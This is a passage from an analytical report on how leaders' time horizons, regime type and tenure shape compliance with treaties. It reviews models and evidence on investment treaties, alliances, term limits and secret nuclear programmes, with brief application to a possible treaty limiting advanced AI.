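Suppose that a leader can gain 10 by cheating in a single year, instead of the usual 4. As in the earlier version of the game, he resists if his effective discount factor is at least 7/8 (0.875) and he expects cooperation to last. The secure leader, with a discount factor of 0.97, is well above that threshold. Now suppose that each year there is a one-in-eight chance that the partner permanently leaves the agreement. His effective discount factor is then 0.97 multiplied by the 0.875 chance that the partner stays, or about 0.85, so he cheats. An autocrat who expects to rule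 for life can therefore have a short horizon for an agreement with a democracy if he thinks the next election may end it. This effect disappears if both of the democracy's main parties support the agreement.

An agreement is particularly vulnerable to elections when one party accepts its terms and the other would reject them. *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith, 2022) models a foreign government that asks for concessions in return for a joint project. In the paper's numerical example, a dovish leader would concede up to two thirds of what the foreign government wants, but a hawkish leader would concede only one third. If the foreign government settles for one third, a hawk who wins the next election still prefers the agreement to none, so he cannot credibly threaten to leave and the terms stand.

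If the foreign government has obtained two thirds from the dove, the hawk would rather have no agreement than keep those terms, so his threat is credible. The model lets him propose the new terms, so he can cut the concessions to zero, and the foreign government accepts because it would rather have the project without concessions than lose it. By pressing the dove for more, the foreign government risks ending up with less than if it had settled for one third.

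Melnick and Smith use the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as an example. Barack Obama's government negotiated it. Donald Trump campaigned against it and withdrew in May 2018. In 2021 Iranians elected Ebrahim Raisi, who wanted more sanctions relief in exchange for reviving the agreement.

An incoming leader who can openly reopen the terms has less need to cheat. The foreign government may be more tempted, since it could want a secret programme in case the next election brings such a leader to power. This is an inference from the model, which covers open bargaining but not secret violations.

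### Punishing the leader instead of the country

Under the leader-specific punishment that McGillivray and Smith propose, turnover favours compliance because citizens can restore cooperation by replacing a leader who cheats. Refusing to cooperate with a known cheat does not count as cheating, so a leader who imposes the punishment keeps a clean record.

Governments often talk as if they followed this strategy. President Bill Clinton said in March 1999, during the Kosovo war, that the United States had "no quarrel with the people of Yugoslavia", and Woodrow Wilson had made the same distinction about Germans in 1917. A Hoover Institution essay that draws on the same research argues that such threats lack force unless citizens know they are conditional. People have less reason to depose a leader if they expect the sanctions to continue under the next one.

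Because an easily replaced leader can lose his job for cheating, McGillivray and Smith expect punishments of accountable leaders to be rare and short, and hostility towards entrenched ones to last for years. They contrast Saddam Hussein, who stayed in power after defeat in the Gulf War and under crippling sanctions, with the victorious George Bush, whom American voters removed in 1992 after a slight economic slowdown. The contrast shows how much easier it was to remove Bush, but it also suggests that an elected leader can behave well abroad and still lose office. The threat of punishment deters him only if he expects compliance to keep him in office.

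Punishment that gives citizens a reason to remove their leader may also backfire against autocrats. Robert Pape, among others, argues that international anger often improves an autocrat's standing at home. McGillivray and Smith reply that public displays of support show that a leader has to work harder to keep his position. That may be true, but he still keeps his position. If a ruler expects prison when he falls, such punishment also makes gambling on a forbidden weapon more attractive to him.

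The strategy works only if the punishment still hurts after the violation. If the weapon gained by cheating gives the country a lasting lead worth 4 a year, citizens would lose by giving it up to restore cooperation worth 3. If the balance of power has shifted far enough, foreign governments may be unable to impose the punishment at all.

If a leader who built a banned weapon is replaced, his successor inherits the weapon but starts with a clean record. A country could therefore cheat, dismiss the leader responsible and keep the weapon. Foreign governments could try to prevent this by refusing to cooperate until the successor dismantles it, but he would agree only if they still had something he needed more than the weapon. The threat to withhold cooperation is strongest while the programme is unfinished, but at that stage foreign governments may not know that it exists.

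## Experiments on how officials and citizens weigh delayed costs

Formal models of treaty-breaking usually assume that a leader applies one discount factor to all future payoffs. Psychologists and political scientists have tested parts of that assumption by asking people to choose between sums of money or react to a hypothetical treaty or conflict. None of the experiments described here asked participants to approve a secret weapons programme, so they provide only indirect evidence about cheating.

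### How distance changes what people picture

According to construal level theory, a theory in psychology, people think about distant events in terms of their general meaning and about near events in practical detail. Ronald Krebs and Aaron Rapport applied the theory to international politics in 2012.

A leader with a constant discount factor discounts sanctions that would begin in five years by the same proportion, whatever they consist of. According to construal level theory, the delay also changes how he imagines them. He thinks of "isolation" or "a damaged reputation" when they are five years away, but of closed export markets, missing machine parts and factory owners demanding to see him when they are a month away. The theory alone does not predict which picture would frighten him more.

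A leader can change his mind as a date approaches if distance reduces the weight he gives to practical considerations more than the weight he gives to ambitions and principles. Suppose a violation would satisfy a national ambition worth 100 units and cause practical difficulties worth 120, both on the same day. A leader with a constant discount factor rejects it at any distance, because delay shrinks both values by the same proportion. If distance instead halves the weight of the difficulties and leaves the ambition untouched, he favours the violation five years ahead, by 100 to 60, and backs out when the day comes. Hyperbolic discounting could not produce this reversal, because it also discounts same-day outcomes equally. A leader might also reject cheating on principle while it is remote, then find the practical gain hard to resist when it is near.

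The theory also covers distance between people. Sanctions that will fall on an unknown successor are distant both because they come later and because they affect someone else, but a discount factor captures only the delay. A government that wants a leader to take its threats into account might therefore do better to publish a detailed list of measures than to promise serious consequences, though this inference would need to be tested on people in office.

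Dvir (2021), in *Shifting Horizons*, tested how time horizons affect the choice of strategy in an international conflict. Dvir argues that people rarely weigh every option. They first rule out options that do not suit their time horizon, then choose from the rest. On this account, people with long horizons would keep a longer and more varied shortlist, because they want the best eventual outcome and know the future is uncertain. Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, screened a set of policies and then selected one. Dvir found that time horizons affected the screening directly and the final choice indirectly.

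A leader under an arms agreement could narrow his options in the same way. If his horizon is short, he might never seriously consider renegotiation, which can take years, and so would choose only between complying and a quick violation. A long horizon would keep slow options open, including renegotiation but also a fifteen-year secret programme.

Dvir also asked why horizons vary, using a survey experiment and statistics on leaders in conflicts between 1918 and 2015. Dvir expected people to think more about the short term when an issue is prominent, an election is near or conditions at home are getting worse, and less when immediate costs, especially casualties, are high. The results indicated that the effect of a personal trait depends on the situation. A leader who was patient when he signed a treaty may therefore be less patient in the crisis that tests it. The experiment's participants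 were volunteers who risked nothing by choosing badly, so its results are better evidence of how people reason than of what a government would do.

### Promises that officials expect their country to break

Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor surveyed 95 senior American policy figures for *No False Promises* (2017), including former members of Congress, trade negotiators, Treasury officials, business executives and people from campaigning organisations. Respondents had an average of 22 years' experience.

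Each participant read about an international trade agreement and estimated the chance that they would sign it, choosing one of five bands, each about 20 percentage points wide. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that an independent body would promptly punish any country that broke the rules, and told the others that the agreement had no formal means of punishment. They then told everyone that their own country had a 50 per cent chance of being unable to meet its obligations, and asked the question again.

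Of the 95 participants, 61 put their chance of signing above 60 per cent before hearing about this risk, and 36 did afterwards. The average answer fell by 0.74 of a band, or about 15 percentage points (the fall calculated from the published counts is slightly smaller, at 0.68). Both groups' averages fell, and the drop was only about 3 points larger in the group whose treaty had enforcement. Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that policy elites dislike making false promises, and that fear of formal punishment does not explain why.

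The fall is too large to dismiss, although the experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about the risk. But more than a third of the participants still leaned towards signing a treaty that their country had an even chance of breaking. Governments also sign treaties they may break. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which the United States signed without a politically viable plan for making the required emissions cuts.

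The conclusion about enforcement is less secure. An earlier version of the paper, *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation* (2015), gives standard errors, which show how precise the estimates are. The table converts the estimates into percentage points. Each row shows how much further the chance of signing fell, allowing for the participant's first answer and the other two factors. The rows for patience and risk aversion compare someone well above average with someone well below it, two standard deviations apart.

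| Factor | Further fall in the chance of signing | Approximate 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty has formal enforcement | 5 points | fall of 13 to rise of 3 |
| Participant is more patient | 11 points | fall of 3 to fall of 19 |
| Participant is more averse to risk | 12 points | fall of 4 to fall of 21 |

The sample of 95 people is too small to rule out that enforcement had no effect, or that its effect was larger than the estimate for patience. The difference between the two estimates could also be due to chance. The researchers reminded all participants that breaking the agreement could reduce their country's credibility, so that everyone would have reputation in mind. They point out that both groups saw this reminder, but a formal penalty may have added little concern for people who were already worried about reputation.

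### What the money choices measure

To measure patience, Hafner-Burton and colleagues asked each participant to make twenty choices between $100 in thirty days and a larger sum in sixty days. They rated participants as more patient the more often they chose the later payment. This task comes close to measuring impatience alone. Both payments lie in the future, so the simple form of present bias cannot affect the choice. The risk of losing office should not affect it either, because participants receive the money whether or not they still have the job.

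This measure is better for ranking people than for supplying numbers for a model. Taken literally, insisting on 102 dollars to wait the extra month implies a yearly discount factor of 0.79, and insisting on 110 dollars implies a factor of 0.32. The leaders in the earlier worked example, with a yearly factor of 0.97, would wait for an extra 25 cents. A senior official who turns down an extra two dollars presumably still cares what happens to the country next year, and may simply not think so small a sum is worth the trouble.

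The more patient participants ranked on the measure, the more reluctant they became to sign once they heard that their country might break the agreement, but the relationship was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.24. The researchers could not assign patience at random, so a related trait may explain the result. They did account for risk aversion, which is an important check. Dvir expected risk-averse people to have short horizons, but in this survey both risk-averse and patient people became more reluctant to sign.

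Hafner-Burton and colleagues use a version of the repeated prisoners' dilemma in which a government can also stay out to explain why patience might have this effect. Staying out yields less each year than mutual cooperation but more than mutual cheating. For example, it could yield 2.5 in McGillivray and Smith's game, where cheating a cooperative partner yields 4, mutual cooperation 3 and mutual cheating 2.

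Suppose a leader expects his country to keep the agreement for two years, break it in the third and lose all cooperation after that. He does better to stay out if his effective discount factor is at least 0.85. A leader who is certain to stay in office has a factor of 0.97 and would refuse to sign. So would one with a survival rate of 0.90, whose factor is 0.873. A leader with a survival rate of 0.75 has a factor of 0.728 and would sign, because he values the early years of cooperation more than he fears the collapse.

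This gives some support to Fearon's warning that patient leaders may have good compliance records partly because of the agreements they declined to sign. It does not show that a patient leader already bound by a treaty would turn down a chance to gain by cheating, because the survey asked about joining a treaty when the country might be unable to comply, not about secretly choosing to violate one. In the 2015 version, Hafner-Burton and colleagues add that people might accept more risk if they stood to lose a treaty they already belonged to, which is the position of a government considering a violation.

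Related 2014 studies by Hafner-Burton and colleagues suggest that patience affects other treaty preferences. Patience was related to whether people wanted to negotiate in larger groups and to whether policy elites rejected unequal bargains. The second relationship is relevant to Fearon's argument that patient governments can hold out for better terms. The studies also found that an enforcement mechanism made people more willing to join an agreement. This fits the later survey if officials see enforcement mainly as protection against cheating by others.

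The 95 policy figures were more patient on average than the students and members of the public who made similar choices in earlier studies. This is weak evidence that political experience makes people more patient, since older and wealthier participants may find it easier to wait for 100 dollars whatever their profession. The variation among the policy figures may matter more. Some almost always waited and others almost never did, so a government's apparent patience could depend on who takes part in the decision.

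### Officials and citizens under different regimes

In *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev designed a study that could show whether regime type matters, which a survey of Americans cannot do. It covers about 2,000 senior bureaucrats in ten countries, both democracies and autocracies, across Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. These bureaucrats work in ministries and agencies that deal with ten policy areas, and many such officials help draft and carry out treaties.

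The study is a conjoint experiment, in which each participant judges several imaginary treaties whose features the researchers vary independently. These features include the treaty's subject, the values it represents, its enforcement, and how well other democracies and autocracies comply with it. The researchers compare the answers to estimate how much each feature changes an official's support for compliance.

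The 2025 conference abstract contains predictions but no results. Schmid and colleagues expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more than officials in autocracies do, especially with agreements on social and political reform. They expect the gap to narrow when a treaty deals with technical matters, respects national autonomy and most other autocracies comply with it. Schmid's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists the project in January 2026 as work in progress, with only a pre-analysis plan (a statement of how researchers will test their hypotheses) available. The study therefore provides no evidence yet on whether regime type affects compliance.

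Even these predictions do not give a clear answer for a treaty limiting advanced AI. A cap on computing power is a technical rule, which should make the views of officials in different regimes more similar, but inspections of data centres would intrude on national autonomy, which could make their views diverge.

Officials may not answer any survey of this kind candidly. An official in an autocracy who is asked whether his government should keep its treaties may give the answer his superiors would want, even if the researchers promise anonymity. A conjoint experiment partly protects against this. If caution added ten points to every answer from officials in one country, a comparison with officials elsewhere would be wrong by ten points, but the measured effect of adding enforcement would not change, because the same ten points would appear with and without it. This protection fails if officials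 are more guarded about some subjects than others, as they probably would be about a secret weapon. The comparison between regimes is therefore the hardest result to trust, although it matters most here.

Some evidence on citizens comes from climate policy. In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States, giving randomly chosen groups different information about how other countries were behaving. They concluded that other countries' failures to keep their commitments were unlikely to weaken support for the agreement. If publics react this mildly to broken promises, a violator has less reason to fear that they will push their governments to retaliate. But another country's secret weapon is far more alarming than its missed emissions target, and the experiment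 did not ask people to judge a breach by their own government or a penalty that would arrive years later.

Bureaucrats and former legislators can tell researchers what they would advise, but they do not face a leader's risks. A career civil servant may expect to keep his post under the next government and to deal with any sanctions himself, which gives him a reason to favour compliance that a departing president lacks. The treaty in the experiment is also hypothetical, so nobody can lose a job over it. The surveys can therefore measure officials' patience, but they provide little evidence of how a ruler would choose if he expected to lose power next year and then go to prison.

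## Statistics on tenure, regime type and keeping agreements

Leaders have signed thousands of treaties and broken some, and political scientists have compared these decisions with the leaders' prospects of staying in office. Too few secret breaches of arms agreements are known for this kind of analysis. The larger data sets cover investment treaties, military alliances and armed disputes, where other governments or investors can usually see what a leader has done.

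### Estimating how long a leader expects to stay

No data set records how long leaders expected to stay in office. The time they actually served is a poor substitute, because a president ousted in a coup after two years may have expected to rule for twenty and planned accordingly. Researchers therefore often estimate the risk of removal from information available at the time. Using a list of leaders and the dates on which each gained and lost power, they fit a statistical model of how the yearly risk varies with factors such as economic growth, type of government and time already served. They treat a leader as having a short horizon in years when the predicted risk is high.

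In *Cooperative Autocracies*, Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2018) modelled the removal of leaders outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, between 1960 and 2013. Their estimates show how the method works, although they set out to explain removal rather than measure horizons. Each extra percentage point of economic growth lowers the risk of removal by about 4 per cent. A leader whose yearly risk is 10 per cent in a stagnant economy would therefore face a risk of about 8.2 per cent if growth were five points higher. His survival rate would rise from 0.90 to about 0.92, and his expected time left in office from nine years to eleven.

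A researcher's prediction of a leader's risk of removal may differ from the leader's own estimate. He may know of a plot that economic statistics don't reflect, or he may be unaware of one that others know about. The variables used to make the prediction can also affect treaties directly. For example, a fast-growing country attracts foreign investors, who may ask for a treaty, so its government could appear to have signed because it felt secure when it was responding to investors. The predicted risk also leaves out what will happen to the leader after he loses office, which may worry him more than when he loses it.

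### Longer horizons and investment treaties

In a bilateral investment treaty, two governments promise to protect each other's investors. If the host government seizes an investor's factory, the investor can usually take that government to an international tribunal. The factory is like the early prize in the model of cheating, because the leader gets it at once and the country may lose investment for years afterwards.

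Autocrats who expect to stay in power sign more investment treaties, according to a study of pairs of countries from 1971 to 2009 (Chen and Ye, 2020, *Cost of Compliance, Autocratic Time Horizon, and Investment Treaty Formation*). Chen and Ye contrast Egypt and Sudan, neighbouring autocracies with similar amounts of foreign investment. Egypt had signed 33 treaties with capital-exporting countries in the Global North, and Sudan had signed five.

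Chen and Ye explain the pattern by what an autocrat would give up by complying. One who might fall next year may need to seize a company's assets to pay the people keeping him in power, so he has reason to avoid a treaty that forbids it. One who expects to rule for a long time can give up some of that freedom in exchange for more investment. This is close to Olson's argument about stationary bandits. But Chen and Ye counted signatures, and autocrats who sign more treaties may not keep more of them.

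Blake's *Thinking Ahead* (2013) examined the wording of a random sample of 342 investment treaties, focusing on national treatment, the duty to treat foreign investors no worse than domestic ones. Among countries that received more foreign direct investment than they sent abroad, governments with longer time horizons were more likely to weaken this duty and keep room to change their policies. Blake argues that a government that expects to be in power for a long time also expects conditions to change and wants to be free to respond, whereas one that expects to leave soon gives up freedom that mostly its successors would have used.

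The two explanations differ on when a treaty's restrictions begin to hurt. Chen and Ye's insecure autocrat feels them immediately, while in Blake's account they matter later, when a government with a short horizon expects to be out of office. Both could be right about different leaders, since a ruler who fears a coup may need freedom to act this month in a way that a cabinet expecting to lose the next election may not. For an arms agreement, much would depend on the weapon. A ban on missiles that the generals already want would hurt an insecure ruler at once, but a ban on something that will matter in twenty years would hardly affect him.

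Blake's result also makes compliance records harder to compare. A government that negotiated a loose obligation has fewer chances to break it, so a clean record may reflect loose drafting as much as patience. Blake accounted for some countries being more likely than others to sign investment treaties, but he measured the treaties' terms, not what governments did afterwards.

### Whether security leads to treaties or treaties to security

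Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff reverse Chen and Ye's explanation, arguing that investment treaties help autocrats stay in power. If they are right, when researchers find that secure autocrats have signed many treaties, the treaties may be the cause of that security rather than the result.

In their model, a foreign firm cannot tell whether a leader will seize its investment. He will do so if

a ≤ 1/(rB),

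where a is the weight he gives to public welfare, r is the political support he gains for each extra worker in a job, and B is the value to him of holding office. B includes the income he expects to extract in later years. A leader who expects to last should therefore have a larger B and be less inclined to seize anything, although the model does not test this.

An investment treaty reduces investors' risk most in countries where the government is most likely to seize their assets. Suppose an autocrat has a 60 per cent chance of seizing an investment and an elected government has a 10 per cent chance. If domestic courts would reverse 20 per cent of seizures, the investor has a 52 per cent chance of keeping the investment in the autocracy and a 92 per cent chance in the democracy. If a treaty gives the investor access to a tribunal that would reverse 70 per cent of seizures, these chances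 rise to 82 and 97 per cent. The extra investment helps an autocrat keep power by creating jobs, and it may also help by enriching his supporters, for example through joint ventures with their companies.

The statistics fit this account. Arias and colleagues estimate that signing a first treaty reduces a leader's risk of removal by 87 per cent in the most autocratic countries. The effect weakens as countries become more democratic. The Polity scale runs from −10 for the most autocratic governments to 10 for the most democratic, and at scores of 5 or more they could not distinguish the effect from zero.

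An 87 per cent reduction in the risk of removal is hard to believe. It would lower a yearly risk of 10 per cent to 1.3 per cent and, if it lasted, extend the leader's expected time in office from nine more years to about 76. Arias and colleagues' published coefficients seem to imply a smaller effect, about 40 per cent in the version with their main economic controls. That would lower the risk to 6 per cent and extend the leader's expected time in office to about 16 more years. They also report that the effect declines the longer a leader has been in office.

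Reverse causation could account for some of this. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus signed 50 investment treaties, compared with 10 for Yitzhak Rabin of Israel, but a leader who holds office for decades has more time to sign treaties. The statistical model addresses this simple form of the problem by comparing leaders who have served equally long. It less easily addresses the case of an autocrat who feels secure for reasons missing from the data, signs treaties because he feels secure, and then stays in office for those same reasons.

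Arias and colleagues tried several remedies, including matching leaders in similar circumstances and using an instrumental variable, which affects whether a leader signs but should not affect his survival in any other way. The results held, though nobody can fully verify that the variable meets this last condition. The evidence from bond prices is more persuasive because prices move daily.

Arias and colleagues found rises in government bond prices around the day a leader signed a treaty, and better credit ratings, only in autocracies. The price rises are more likely to come from the treaty itself than from the leader's general security in office, which does not suddenly increase on the day he signs.

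A leader's security in office and treaties may well reinforce each other. An arms agreement could also lengthen the time horizon of an autocrat who signed it, if it brought enough trade or aid. But it creates fewer joint ventures for his supporters, who might gain more from a secret weapons programme.

### States that sign because they already mean to comply

Fearon warned that records of compliance can mislead because governments choose which agreements to join. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asked whether states comply because a legal commitment compels them to or because of the conditions that led them to sign. She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, which restricts members' controls on payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons had earlier used the same article to study the effect of legal commitments.

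Suppose that 50 states follow a rule 90 per cent of the time and 50 others follow it 40 per cent of the time. Forty states from the first group and ten from the second sign a treaty containing the rule. Signatories then comply 80 per cent of the time and the rest 50 per cent. The treaty appears to improve compliance by 30 percentage points, although it has not changed any state's behaviour.

A researcher who could observe how inclined each state was to comply would compare equally inclined states and find no effect. But some of the reasons a government is willing to comply can't be observed, and von Stein argues that researchers have to account for these as well as the ones they can measure.

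In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that treaties can both screen states and constrain them. If the treaty in the example raised compliance among the ten reluctant signatories from 40 to 60 per cent, overall compliance among signatories would be 84 per cent. Most of the 34-point gap would still come from selection, but the treaty would have changed behaviour among the reluctant signatories, where it mattered most. Simmons and Hopkins also objected that von Stein's statistical method relies on strong assumptions about unobservable factors, and argued that selection bias explains little of the difference between her results and Simmons's.

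Some governments sign agreements they intend to violate. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, argue that authoritarian governments sign the convention and then deliberately violate it to show domestic opponents how far they will go to keep power. Opponents have to see the violation for this to work, so the argument does not extend to a secret weapons programme. It does mean that a signature is weak evidence of good intentions when the government benefits from signing.

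### Regime type and reliability

Arias and colleagues report that, up to 2010, investors had brought fewer than one investment claim against the average autocracy and almost three against the average democracy. Investors had never taken Qatar or Belarus to a tribunal, but had taken Mexico 19 times and Canada 15. These counts don't necessarily show that autocracies keep treaties better. Arias and colleagues warn that many claims are frivolous, and the number of claims also depends on how many foreign investors a country has and how willing they are to sue.

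In *Can you trust a dictator*, Chyzh (2014) distinguished between types of autocracy and studied the decision to sign together with the decision to comply. Most types differed little or not at all from democracies in either decision. The exception was bossism, in which one man dominates a ruling party, as Stalin seems to have done. Bosses were more likely than democracies to enter agreements and less likely to keep them.

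This supports Weeks's view that colleagues with independent standing can restrain an autocrat much as institutions restrain an elected leader. It also suggests that the advantage earlier studies found for democracy may have come from including bosses in the autocratic average. The screening that von Stein describes seems to fail for bosses in particular, since they sign agreements that a more constrained government would decline.

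Chyzh also found that governments of every type were more likely to sign agreements with bosses than with democracies, but less likely to comply with the ones they signed with bosses. A boss might therefore violate some agreements because his partner cheated or because he expected it to. The classification of regimes may be another weakness, because whether a ruler controls his party or merely leads it often becomes clear only from what he gets away with. Researchers may therefore find it hard to classify him without already knowing something about his conduct.

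A leader who keeps agreements may also be succeeded by one who does not. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied bilateral military alliances from 1919 to 2001. They recorded when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had. A party backed by trade unions replacing one backed by landowners would count, but a general replacing another with the same backers would not. Such a change made non-democracies more likely to end an alliance before its scheduled date, but made no difference in democracies.

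Democracies change leaders more often than autocracies, but their institutions seem to limit what a new leader does to existing alliances, contrary to the expectation that frequent elections make democracies unreliable. Leeds and colleagues' result is compatible with Chyzh's, because an autocracy could keep its agreements while the same coalition rules and abandon them when another takes over. If so, a government negotiating with an autocrat would need to know how long he is likely to last, who might replace him, and who supports those possible successors.

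The finding is an average over alliances and will not fit every agreement. The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement after the presidency changed parties, though the Senate had never approved it as a treaty. Ending an alliance early is also public, so it is more like withdrawing from an arms agreement than secretly violating one. A new leader who dislikes an arms agreement might leave it openly, in which case turnover would help other governments predict withdrawals more than violations.

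### Term limits, coups and the use of force

Research on armed conflict helps separate the effect of a leader's time horizon from that of his accountability. A president in his last permitted term has a short horizon and a secure autocrat has a long one, but neither's time in office depends on what he does. They should therefore behave differently if the horizon matters more, and alike if accountability does.

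Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2015), in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace*, compared pairs of countries using data they had collected for 1816 to 2001. They estimated the probability that a pair would have a militarised dispute, meaning anything from a threat of force to war, in a given year. The estimates control for military balance, alliances, distance, shared borders and other factors. The last column, calculated from their standard errors, shows how precise the estimates are.

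| Pair of countries | Predicted yearly probability of a dispute | Approximate 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Two democracies without term limits | 0.16% | 0.08 to 0.24% |
| Two democracies, at least one leader in the first of two permitted terms | 0.24% | 0.12 to 0.36% |
| Two democracies, at least one leader who cannot run again | 0.53% | 0.31 to 0.75% |
| Two autocracies | 0.57% | 0.49 to 0.65% |
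| One democracy and one autocracy | 0.63% | 0.32 to 0.94% |

Democracies are much more peaceful towards each other than autocracies are, but the difference almost disappears when a term limit prevents one of the leaders from running again. Countries with term limits may differ from those without them in other ways. Such differences are less likely to explain the result, because first-term leaders also govern under term limits and still have few disputes.

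To explain the pattern, Conconi and colleagues use a repeated prisoners' dilemma in which voters re-elect leaders who keep the peace and dismiss those who attack. With the payoffs from McGillivray and Smith's version of the game, an autocrat again needs a discount factor of at least 1/2 to keep the peace. An elected leader needs only 1/4 if holding office is worth another 2 units a period and voters always punish an attack. In a final term the threshold returns to 1/2, because the leader cannot be re-elected. The model also accounts for the high rate of conflict in mixed pairs, because peace requires both leaders to be willing and so depends on the less restrained one. An arms agreement between a democracy and an autocracy could likewise depend on its less restrained member.

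The model assumes that all leaders care about their country's gains and losses after leaving office, so in it a departing president is no more warlike than an autocrat for life. It also assumes that nobody can remove an autocrat, which Weeks would dispute. A weakness of the statistics is that they don't show which side wanted a dispute. Conconi and colleagues cite research by Haynes, who found that opponents are more likely to resist threats from presidents who cannot run again. Some of the extra disputes may therefore occur because other governments take these presidents less seriously. But Zeigler and colleagues, whom they also cite, studied who started conflicts in 48 democracies between 1976 and 2000, and found that leaders in their final terms started more.

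*The Politics of Diversion* examines the risk of losing power directly, using a new measure of leaders' time horizons. Leaders with short horizons were more likely to use force, but only if they risked losing office unconstitutionally, for instance in a coup. The diversionary theory of war predicts this link between short horizons and force, since it holds that leaders start foreign conflicts to distract attention from trouble at home.

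This seems to conflict with the findings on term limits, since a president in his final term has a short horizon and leaves constitutionally. The two kinds of leader probably act for different reasons. The president no longer has re-election to keep him cautious, while a ruler who fears a coup may hope that a foreign conflict will save him. A leader who might lose the next election has neither reason, because he can still gain from behaving well. Causation may also run the other way, since a ruler who picks fights abroad may give his officers a reason to overthrow him.

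### From visible breaches to secret ones

The actions in these studies are all visible to the people they affect. An investor knows that he has lost his factory, an ally knows that the alliance is over, and voters know that their country has gone to war. When a leader violates an arms agreement through a secret weapons programme, the people affected do not know. If an elected leader in Conconi and colleagues' model could hide what he had done until after his last election, he would face the same incentives as a president who cannot run again. The difference in restraint between democracies and autocracies in the table may therefore shrink when the breach is secret, unless legislators, officials or journalists can expose it in time.

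The investment evidence is also a limited guide to arms agreements, because a tribunal can order a government to pay for what it took but cannot restore a military balance once a rival has a working weapon. Arias and colleagues assume that signing an investment treaty does not change the leader's own behaviour and only improves the investor's chance of getting the money back.

The investment evidence may carry over best on timing. A nuclear programme that takes fifteen years doesn't bring a gain as quickly as seizing a factory does. A forbidden AI training run might bring one that quickly, if Finke's figures for building data centres are a guide, and so could tempt an insecure autocrat for much the same reason. Chen and Ye's results suggest that such a leader would be reluctant to sign an agreement. That reluctance would offer less protection under an AI treaty, because a government could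 gain from signing if its signature persuaded rivals to slow down.

A larger collection of known arms violations would help, but it would not correct for differences in how often violations are detected. Suppose that two kinds of government each break one agreement in ten, but inspectors catch 80 per cent of the violations by the first kind and 40 per cent of those by the second. The records would show eight violations per hundred agreements for the first and four for the second, so the governments that were better at hiding violations would appear to commit half as many.

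## Statistics on which leaders pursue forbidden weapons

Inspectors and historians have uncovered enough secret nuclear programmes for political scientists to compare the governments that ran them with those that did not. For years these comparisons showed little difference between democracies and autocracies. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way found in 2004 that a country's score on the Polity scale had no clear effect on whether it pursued nuclear weapons. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found much the same in 2007, and Scott Sagan's 2011 review listed this as one of the few points on which researchers agreed.

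In theory, democracies could have been either more or less likely than autocracies to pursue forbidden weapons. An elected government may struggle to hide a weapons laboratory from its legislature and press. But nuclear weapons have often been popular in India, Pakistan and France, so a politician competing for votes might gain by building them.

### Personalist rulers

In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) argue that earlier studies missed an effect because they treated all autocracies alike. They measured each ruler's personal power with eight yes-or-no questions, including whether high office depended on his favour and whether he personally controlled the security forces. A regime counts as personalist if more than half the answers are yes. The Soviet Union is therefore personalist under Stalin but not under Khrushchev, and China under Mao but not under Jiang Zemin.

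A draft of the article, Way and Weeks (2012), gives estimates for 1946 to 2009. Researchers disagree about when some programmes began and whether others went far enough to count, so Way and Weeks ran their tests with two lists of dates. In the table, the odds are the chance that a government is pursuing a weapon divided by the chance that it is not.

| Personalist regimes compared with all others | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
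|---|---|---|
| Share of years spent pursuing a weapon | 7.0% against 2.1% | 5.4% against 2.7% |
| Odds of pursuing one in a given year, basic model | 11 times | 25 times |
| Same odds, with economic controls and without the smallest economies | 5 times | 6 times |
| Yearly risk of starting a programme, basic model | 2.5 times | 2.4 times |

The gap appears with both lists and remains when Way and Weeks include governments that only explored the idea. Other autocracies did not differ significantly from democracies, which helps explain why the older studies found so little.

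The size of the gap is much less certain. The estimate falls between the second and third rows, and Way and Weeks attribute almost all of that fall to missing economic data, which removed the years after 2000. Libya and North Korea, both personalist, were still pursuing weapons then, so a few countries can change the estimate a lot. The result held when Way and Weeks dropped North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time, but they did not drop all four together. The bottom row depends on only 17 programme starts in one list and 15 in the other. An approximate 95 per cent range for the figure of 2.5 is 0.9 to 6.7, which includes the possibility of no difference.

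Way and Weeks think personalist rulers want the bomb partly because they fear for their regimes. Foreign governments may want to remove such a ruler, but an army strong enough to stop them could also overthrow him. Saddam Hussein feared a coup so much that he limited communication between his senior officers, which made it almost impossible for them to plan or train. A nuclear programme gives the new military power to scientists, who are much less likely to lead a coup. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, notes that two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes later lost both power and their lives, which gives other dictators a personal reason to continue theirs.

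Personalist rulers also face few constraints at home. Kim Jong Il could keep spending on nuclear weapons while many North Koreans starved, because nobody in the government could stop him. Such rulers may still be vulnerable to sanctions. Way and Weeks cite research by Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright, who found that sanctions destabilise personalist dictators more than party or military rulers. They suggest that other autocrats may risk sanctions only when their support at home is unusually strong.

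We can't tell from either explanation whether these rulers have long or short time horizons. Way and Weeks measured how much power a ruler had, but not how long he expected to keep it.

### Former rebels

Fuhrmann and Horowitz's *When Leaders Matter* (2013) instead studied leaders' personal histories, recording whether each of 1,322 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000 had previously taken part in an attempt to overthrow a government. The definition of a rebel is broad enough to include Mao, de Gaulle and the nonviolent Nehru, and former rebels account for about 36 per cent of the observations.

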